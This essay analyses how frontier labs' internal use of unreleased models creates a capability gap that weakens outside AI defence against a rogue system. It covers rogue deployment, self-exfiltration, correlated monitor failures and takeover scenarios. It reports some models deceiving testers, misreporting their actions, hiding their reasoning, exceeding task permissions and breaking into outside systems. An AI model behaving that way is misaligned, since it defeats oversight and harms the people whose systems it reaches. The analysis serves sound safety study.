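# How AI labs' internal use of unreleased models affects outside defence against a rogue AI

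## Internal deployment and the hope that many AI systems can check a rogue one

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it has developed while nobody else can use it. This is ordinary practice at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers and researchers work with a new model while customers still have the previous one. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that this period lasts months, and that the internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

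Some people who take seriously the danger of an AI system slipping out of human control expect that many other AI systems, run by other people, would notice it and fight back. Internal deployment matters to this hope because most people outside the labs can only run models that a lab has released. If the rogue system began as an unreleased model, it may be stronger than anything they have.

### From training to public release

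Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an unusually clear example of the stages a model goes through. Labs normally publish a system card, a long document on how they built and tested a model, when they start selling access to it. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

A lab first trains a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of examples. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew these from the open internet, from datasets both public and private, and from synthetic data, meaning text that other models had written. In post-training, the lab turns this predictor into an assistant that behaves in line with a written set of values. The process produces several versions of the model. Anthropic saved snapshots at various points, and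 it also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it used in some of its tests for dangerous abilities.

Testing overlaps with training and with use. Anthropic ran its own evaluations of Mythos Preview and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control. Early results in training had suggested a very capable model, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening an early version to widespread internal use. This was the company's first such review, meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage its own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss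 of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during the monitored internal use that followed the review. Internal deployment is therefore partly a test, which the lab runs on its own infrastructure.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, gives the standard definition of internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and its report was the first full treatment of internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Kwon and Casper, distinguishes internal deployment from development, when a model is not yet operational. An internally deployed model is already doing useful work, but only for the organisation that made it.

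Unlike Apollo's definition, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes models that the public can also use, as long as the lab uses them for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes its research, development or operations. The paper is about what labs should disclose, and a released model with write access to the training code is as relevant to that as a secret one. For the question of who has the stronger model, the word "exclusively" in Apollo's definition is important, because a lab that uses its own released model has no advantage in capability over its customers, whatever permissions it gives the model.

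After internal deployment, a lab may give the model to a chosen group of outside partners in a limited release. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so it gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project does not count this as public deployment, and guesses that a limited release loses most of the benefits of a public one.

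The last stage is public release, when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it. The release lag is the time from first internal deployment to public release.

Some models used internally have no planned release, so the lag between internal use and release has no end date. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff were using it heavily and found it noticeably better on many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

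### What unreleased models do inside a lab

In a risk assessment that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it used the model heavily internally for coding, generating data and "agentic" work, in which a model pursues a goal through many steps, running programs and reading the results, without a person approving each step. The company used it in research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes with a person closely involved and sometimes without. Anthropic judged the model highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would otherwise take a human specialist hours or days.

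Charnock and colleagues give a longer list of privileged tasks, including evaluating other models, doing alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. They also collect labs' disclosures about internal use. OpenAI has described its research team using Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview.

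A model used in these ways helps to produce its successors. It writes code for the next training run, generates some of the data and helps to grade the outcome. This gives labs a commercial reason to hold a good model back for longer than testing requires. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a company with a model that speeds up research has little reason to sell it to competitors.

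A model also tends to have more freedom inside the lab than when customers use it. According to Kwon and Casper, customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, with filters and refusal training in place. Employees may use helpful-only versions and rewrite the model's standing instructions. The model may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Permissions vary. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, for example, but still concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under assessment, and that it could not rule out any of the dangers on the basis of limited permissions alone.

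### Danger before release

For some years, the labs' safety policies concentrated on testing before public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised this focus in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. METR argued that testing a product before sale makes sense when the main risk falls on the buyer, as with cars and toys, but that a powerful AI model can harm people who never buy it, even while it is still in the lab. Thieves might steal its parameters, or employees might secretly use it for their own ends. AI agents might also pursue goals that nobody gave them, by sabotaging further research, copying themselves to computers outside the company, or winning over human supporters. METR called for tests before widespread internal use, better internal monitoring and more disclosure. Three months later, Apollo Research published a longer treatment,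 *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which rests on the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. California and New York have since passed laws that explicitly mention internal use.

The hope that many AI systems can check a rogue one concerns agents with goals of their own. A rogue AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Both conditions are necessary. A model that helps an employee commit a crime is being misused, but it isn't rogue, because it is doing what its user wants. A model that botches a task but stops when told to isn't rogue either, because it is still under control.

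A model can go rogue without leaving its developer's computers. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview distinguishes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its parameters to outside machines and runs there, from a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which it keeps running unnoticed on the company's own computers. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In 2026, METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic on what Wiblin calls the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside their labs. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and by August it had raised its broader estimate to "low".

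### Safety in numbers

One view is that what happens after an AI system goes rogue depends on what the world's other AI systems are doing. The computer scientist Boaz Barak sets out a version of this view in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). Barak does not expect every AI system to be well behaved, but thinks the world can handle some bad ones if the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI models goes to systems that faithfully obey responsible people, and if those people have made defence easier than attack. On this view, a rogue system would be like a criminal in a well-policed city, outnumbered and short of resources.

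Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position in response to *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In its scenario, a single leading company builds a superhuman AI system that deceives its makers and eventually kills off humanity with a bioweapon. Buterin objects that the scenario leaves everyone else oddly passive, a reply that Kokotajlo quotes and answers in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). If the strongest AI can cover the planet with factories by 2030, Buterin argues, then the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with the sensors, lamps and air filters needed to limit an engineered plague. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them.

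Eric Drexler thinks many stories of AI takeover are wrong to assume that all the capable AI systems would band together against people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely selfish superintelligence.

In each version, the defenders' systems must not fail in the same way as the system they are guarding against. If two AI monitors each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if both miss the same attacks, because they learned the same blind spot from the same data, the second monitor adds nothing and one attack in ten still gets through. A flaw that several AI systems share because they have similar data, designs or training is called a correlated flaw, and it may cause them to fail together.

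There are reasons to expect such flaws. In the same discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Demski added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another. Synthetic data is an obvious way for this to happen, since a model trained on another model's output may pick up its faults along with its skills. If the defenders' systems are misaligned, they might also help the rogue system, or quietly do a poor job of building defences against it.

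A careful defender would therefore look for a system from another developer, with a different training history, or perhaps an older model that people have had time to study. It would not simply buy the best available model related to the one it fears.

### The argument in five premises

This preference for difference makes internal deployment a problem for the hope that many AI systems can check a rogue one, because outside defenders can choose only among the models available to them. Outside defenders are organisations other than the originating lab that would use AI to detect, resist or contain a rogue system.

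1. Labs use new models internally well before they release them.
2. Those models are materially more capable than the released models of the same moment.
3. Outside defenders must use released or older models, and this applies above all to defenders whose systems are chosen for being different.
4. A rogue system is likely to start from an unreleased model inside a lab.
5. The capability gap between the rogue system and the defenders' systems then largely decides the contest.

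The conclusion is that outside AI systems are a weaker check on a rogue system than a comparison of public models suggests.

The second premise includes the word "materially" because a long release lag does not guarantee a large capability gap, which is the difference in what two models can do at the same moment. A lab might use a model for half a year before release and gain little from it, if the model is only slightly better than the one already released.

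The third premise is that most defenders can use only the models on the market, as is the case for a hospital, bank or government agency with no special arrangement. Partners in a limited release can use better models, and rival labs have unreleased models of their own, but the hope of checking a rogue AI relies on the broad mass of defenders.

The fourth premise rests on the observation that labs use new models internally before releasing them, often with broad permissions. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a scenario in which a lab uses an internal model to automate its research, and that model builds a more capable successor. If the first model is misaligned, it is well placed to shape the successor's goals, and the decisive failure then happens before the public sees either model.

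In reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo worried that well-behaved AI systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it, because the stronger system might think of a strategy the defenders had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours also touches on whether competitors in an AI race would stay close in capability.

If the five premises hold, the capability gap that matters is between the best model inside one lab and the models that defenders elsewhere can run. Defenders' models may also trail the public frontier if defenders have given up some capability for the sake of difference. An observer who finds that several labs' public models are close in capability may reasonably infer that no single system could overpower the rest, but that comparison leaves out the rogue system, which has not been released.

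## How long labs use models before the public gets them

The first premise, that labs use new models well before releasing them, is hard to check because labs announce the exact date of a public release but rarely say when their own staff started using the model. Anthropic did give that date for Claude Mythos Preview. For most other models, outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as the day an outside tester first got access. This evidence suggests that internal use starts anywhere from under two weeks to about ten months before release, and many of these figures are minimums.

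### Where to start counting

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. Neither period starts when staff could first use the model for their work. The model probably needed some post-training before it was useful internally, so seven months is best read as an upper limit on how long OpenAI had a useful GPT-4 before releasing it.

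Two accurate counts are much further apart for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Buck and Anders say the company kept it secret for ten months, because a research system known as Q* existed by November 2023. But *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of publicly documented test dates that miclchen compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked, dates METR's access to o1-preview, the version the public got, to only nine days before launch. The first count is roughly how long OpenAI had the method to itself, and the second is how long before launch one outside tester had a nearly finished model. OpenAI's staff probably used o1 for more than nine days but less than ten months before its release.

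Counting how long a lab has a model before the public is easier from the announcement, but that leaves out the time when the lab used the model in secret. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released a public model of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks later. The gap was fifteen weeks counting from when staff first used Mythos Preview.

For assessing the danger of a rogue system, the release lag is best measured from first internal use, because that is when a model begins doing real work on the company's own systems. But a model can already act on the world during testing, so a lag measured from first staff use leaves out some of the relevant time. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time,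 not helping staff.

### The dated cases

In the table, "testers" marks the day an outside evaluator first received a version of the model, and these dates come from miclchen's list. The lab must have had the model by then, so the true lags may be longer than the ones shown for these dates. A dash means no date is known.

| Model | First known internal date | Limited release | Public release | Lag |
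|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about August 2022 (end of pretraining) | — | March 2023 | about 7 months from pretraining |
| o1 | November 2023 (Q*, a research system) | — | 12 September 2024, as o1-preview | about 10 months from Q* |
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 (testers) | — | 13 May 2024 | at least 2.5 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 (testers) | — | 7 August 2025 | at least 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 (testers) | — | 5 February 2026 | at least 12 days |
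| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (staff use) | 7 April 2026 | none | 6 weeks to partners; no public release |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 (testers) | — | 23 April 2026 | at least 3 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026; offline from 12 June to about 1 July | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July 2026 (training) | 3 September 2026 | about 7 September 2026 | at least 7 weeks from training |
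| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 (safety tests) | — | cancelled | no release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | late October 2026 (unconfirmed trace) | — | 17 November 2026 | at least 2 to 3 weeks, if the trace is genuine |

The release date for GPT-5.5 comes from *GPT 6*, a running log of OpenAI model news. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models that their developers appear to have used internally before release, but gives no dates for when that use began.

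These cases are probably not representative. miclchen includes only models for which someone disclosed how long testers had access, and warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. Testers also tend to start late, as METR did with o1. Anthropic gave an exact starting date for a model that worried it enough to justify a special review, and a lab is likely to hold such a model longer before release than an ordinary one.

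An average lag over released models is also biased towards short lags, because it leaves out any model that staff use for a year and then retire without releasing. Anthropic's Model 2 is one example of an unreleased model that the average would miss. Another is an internal research model that featured in Anthropic's 2026 review of its own cybersecurity tests. The review found three incidents in which models had reached other organisations' live systems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the research model was one of those involved.

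### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview exactly six weeks after its own staff began using it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues accordingly say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it was available internally for at least six weeks before the announcement. The public never got this model, whose name makes it easy to confuse with Anthropic's other 2026 models of the same class.

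On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The public therefore waited fifteen weeks for abilities that Anthropic's staff had had since February. That is the lag for this class of models; Fable 5's own lag is unknown, because the launch announcement doesn't say when staff began using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published about two weeks after Fable 5's launch, was still correct to say that Mythos had been in internal use for four months without a public release.

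Even on 9 June, the public did not get full access to Fable 5. When a user's question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry triggered its filters, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Ordinary customers could now use Fable 5 for most work, but they were still using the older model for hacking and related defensive work.

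Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reported that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned around 1 July. The order's terms did not cover American employees, so the lag between internal and public access resumed for almost three weeks, during which some staff could lawfully use models that no customer could.

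Later versions were released with less trouble. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 9 November as the release date for Fable 5.2. It is unknown how long staff had used either version before its release.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the earliest documented dates for GPT-6 Astra. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, so the model already existed in some form. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have what the company calls "critical"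 hacking ability.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, at first only for organisations in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days". Subscribers complained and the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes. Paying customers then had access by about 7 September. This public release came seven weeks after the first documented training.

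Seven weeks only approximates Astra's release lag, because the date when staff first used the model for their work is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted its deployment for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. Such steps can shorten the measured lag by delaying staff use, without getting the model to the public any sooner.

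OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for later GPT-6 versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

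GPT-6.2 Astra may be a product of that further training, but it is a separate model with its own release. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates its launch to 17 November. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* reported that some users had already seen its name in their usage statistics for 26 October to 1 November. This led to speculation that OpenAI was quietly testing it on customers, which OpenAI had not confirmed at the time. If the traces were genuine, a few members of the public were unknowingly using the model two or three weeks before its launch.

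### Estimates of the usual lag

Maheshwari and colleagues say that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally "for weeks or months" before any public release. An exchange in September 2026 gave narrower ranges of two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a newly pretrained one.

The dated cases fit these ranges fairly well when nothing unusual delayed the release. Opus 4.6, whose number suggests an update, had a lag of at least twelve days. GPT-5.5 was newly pretrained, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its lag of at least three weeks is consistent with the range of one to three months. The ranges are too short for models that a lab considers dangerous. Fifteen weeks passed between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and the lag for Mythos Preview itself has no end date. A defender who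 planned for a typical lag of a month or two would make the largest error on these models, which are the most important ones to plan for.

The post by Buck and Anders gives another figure, 2.5 months, which is the median guess of Buck Shlegeris, who drafted it. Shlegeris guesses that seeing the private information available to employees at a frontier AI company would be as useful for making AI go well as seeing now what Shlegeris would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The figure estimates the value of inside information, not the delay before a model's release.

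This measures the value of information. The post explicitly excludes the benefit of using the newest models for research, which is the benefit that a release lag affects. The measure also applies to one unusually well-connected person, who already hears rumours and talks to lab employees, so a typical outsider would presumably need to see further ahead. Much of the value comes from knowing how companies train their models to behave well and how they deal with problems that arise. Shlegeris ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. He thinks employees no longer learn about these much sooner than outsiders do, because companies tend to release models fairly quickly after training and testing.

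The case of Mythos Preview partly supports that last view. Buck and Anders point out that Anthropic published test results soon after staff began using the model. Outside researchers therefore had some idea of its abilities, but they could not run it.

### Competition shortens the lag

A lab that holds back a finished model has to sell an older one in the meantime. OpenAI's lead over rivals let it do this with GPT-4, but Buck and Anders doubt that it could now hold back a leading model for seven months, since that lead has shrunk considerably. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. Any of them that had waited until the new year would have lost customers to the others.

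Investors add to the pressure. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, quotes Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran, who says labs time releases to protect market share, secure business customers and shape investors' expectations. By Sullivan's count, Anthropic went from releasing a new flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 to every 26 days in the second half, up to September, while OpenAI slowed slightly, from every 46 days to every 51. Many of these were cheaper or repackaged versions of earlier models, and the time between wholly new flagships barely changed.

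A lab with several models in progress at once can release one every 26 days and still use each internally for three months before release, so frequent releases do not prove that the lag is short.

Competition could also stop keeping the lag short. Buck and Anders expect the lag to shrink in the near term, but to grow again if one company gets so far ahead, for example because its models are speeding up its own research, that it feels less pressure to release. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, 20% expected public release, and three others thought it would vary by company.

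### Testing, misuse and cost lengthen it

Outside safety testers often get very little time with a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. That is four weeks, more than twice the twelve days between the first known tester access to Opus 4.6 and its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that longer testing may delay releases. A lab can avoid some of the delay by giving testers an earlier version while training continues, but that version may differ considerably from the one the public gets.

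Fear of misuse has caused longer waits. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and it spent the months until June developing them. To release Fable 5 sooner, it then made the model's filters stricter than it wanted, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking by users and against unauthorised actions by the model.

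Such a delay widens the gap between insiders and outsiders if the lab holds back only the public release, because its staff keep using the new model while everyone else waits. If the lab pauses training, its own staff also wait for the better model. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models between 20 September and 1 October, after an internal research model had broken through network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

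Restricting one model may also do little to slow the lab as a whole. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI found that work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed up.

Running a large model for millions of customers is expensive, which gives labs another reason to wait. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power, as well as the hacking risk, probably influenced the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. This is an inference, since Anthropic gave only the hacking risk as its main reason, but later events make it plausible. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and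 restore it once there was enough capacity.

Some large models may never be worth selling. One researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* predicted that labs would train a large model, keep it, and use it to teach the cheaper models that customers get, a technique called distillation. The researcher added that releasing the large model would let competitors distil it too. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) makes a similar point about staged access, which had become common for the most capable models by October 2026. At launch, Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers, with paying customers to follow after more safety tests. Restricting access reduces misuse but also protects a company's advantage over its rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger.

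Governments can also extend the wait. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the order against Fable 5 and a US government restriction on GPT-5.6. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview until it announced general availability on 9 July (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The post also lists laws that require work before a public release, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report, including an assessment of catastrophic risks, before they deploy a new frontier model publicly. A company that already does this work may lose little time, but others can keep using the model internally while they do it.

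### Stronger models in reserve

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, with rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

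The sources were anonymous, and people alarmed about a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. "Far more powerful" is also not a measurement. Some evidence is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

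An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Both answers suggest that the public could wait longer for the strongest models.

The report appeared fifteen days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and a week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If its sources are right, both labs already had much better models than these, which were the best the public had ever been able to use. A lab with several models in progress can release one and still have a better one, so even a short lag on each model may leave outsiders permanently behind.

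## How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

A release lag measures a lab's lead over the public in time. How much more capable the lab's best model is depends on how fast the lab improved its models during that time. The second premise, that unreleased models are materially more capable than the models available to the public at the same time, therefore depends on the rate of progress as well as the lag.

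### Adding up progress over the lag

Let L be the release lag and r(s) the rate at which a lab's best model is improving at time s. If the public always has what the lab had L months ago, the capability gap at time t is

G(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

The gap is the progress the lab has made in the last L months, which its staff can use and the public can't. If the rate r is constant, the gap is r times L, so doubling the rate widens it as much as doubling the lag does. The integral allows for a rate that changes during those months.

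The formula needs a unit of capability, and a convenient one is the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure this. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

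Suppose the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every d months. Over a lag of L months it doubles L/d times, so the lab's model can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the public's model can. About fifteen weeks, or 3.5 months, passed between the first staff use of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of a public model of its class. With that lag, the ratio is about 1.8 if the doubling time is four months and about 11 if it is one month. These values are only illustrations, but they show how sharply the ratio depends on the doubling time.

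METR's measured rate is close to the slower illustration. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 196.5 days over the whole period it studied. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fitted doubling time as of October 2026 was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

| Doubling time | Ratio of task lengths after a lag of 3.5 months |
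|---|---|
| 4 months (illustrative) | 1.8 |
| 1 month (illustrative) | 11 |
| 129 days (METR, models since 2023) | 1.8, or 1.6 to 2.0 across the confidence interval |
| 196.5 days (METR, whole period) | 1.4 |

On the long-run trend, a lab with a fifteen-week lead over its customers has a model that can handle tasks not quite twice as long as theirs can. The gap may be even smaller for an outsider who can choose among several labs' models, because the formula compares a lab only with its own customers, and another lab may have released a better model.

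The trend is much more certain than the measurement of any single model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is thirteen times the bottom, so a true 1.8-fold difference between two models would be too small to detect. The range was this wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few that could set an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models, and its full title includes the warning that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

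### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6

When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the best Claude model available to the public was Opus 4.6, released nineteen days earlier. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026) that the model made a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Mythos Preview came first on 17 of the 18 benchmarks that R&D World counted.

Anthropic also tracks its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it roughly five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only 1.0 point above the trend. Customers who moved to it were still about four points behind Mythos Preview, or three to four months of progress at the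 earlier rate.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that task length doubled 2.86 times in the two months from Opus 4.6's launch to Mythos Preview's announcement, which would take the 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 87. At METR's average rate, it would have reached only about 17 hours in that time. The 87-hour figure is a rough conversion from benchmark scores. Eight months of progress at METR's doubling time would give about 44 hours, which is still far above 17. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview also completed two of the three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

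Another test gives a different rate. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup therefore doubled every two and a half to three months. If this were the right measure of capability, a lag of 3.5 months would correspond to a capability ratio of about 2.5.

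The smooth formula missed the jump because progress reaches a lab's staff one model at a time. The gap widens by a whole model on the day staff get a new one, and closes again when the public gets an equivalent. Over a few years the average gap equals the average rate of progress times the lag, so the formula works for general planning, but it may be badly wrong on a particular day. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic's customers were behind its staff by most of an unusually large step, and the second premise is easiest to defend in periods like that.

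### Model 2 and the unevenness of the lead

Anthropic's Model 2, the internal model with no planned release, shows how much one model's measured lead over another can vary between tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cites figures from the company's August 2026 disclosure. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On AECI, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi puts at about a month of progress.

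Some of the difference on the research test may be noise. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic considers Mythos 5 comparable and, in most cases, somewhat stronger. But Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was nearly three times that gap, and staff found Model 2 noticeably better for their work. thezvi guesses that the index figure is too low, because Anthropic built the model for internal use and may not have tried to give it many general skills.

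If so, one month fairly describes Model 2's lead in general ability but is misleading about its lead in research. The 12.5 points can't be converted into months without knowing how fast earlier models had been improving on that test. A defender worried about hacking therefore learns little from hearing that a lab is "a month ahead". The lead in hacking might be larger than the average, or close to zero if the lab spent its effort on research ability.

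Measures also differ on whether progress is accelerating. The research group Epoch AI checked four and found acceleration in three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions. Models improve at the tasks labs train them for, and a lab that wants help with its own research will train its models to do research.

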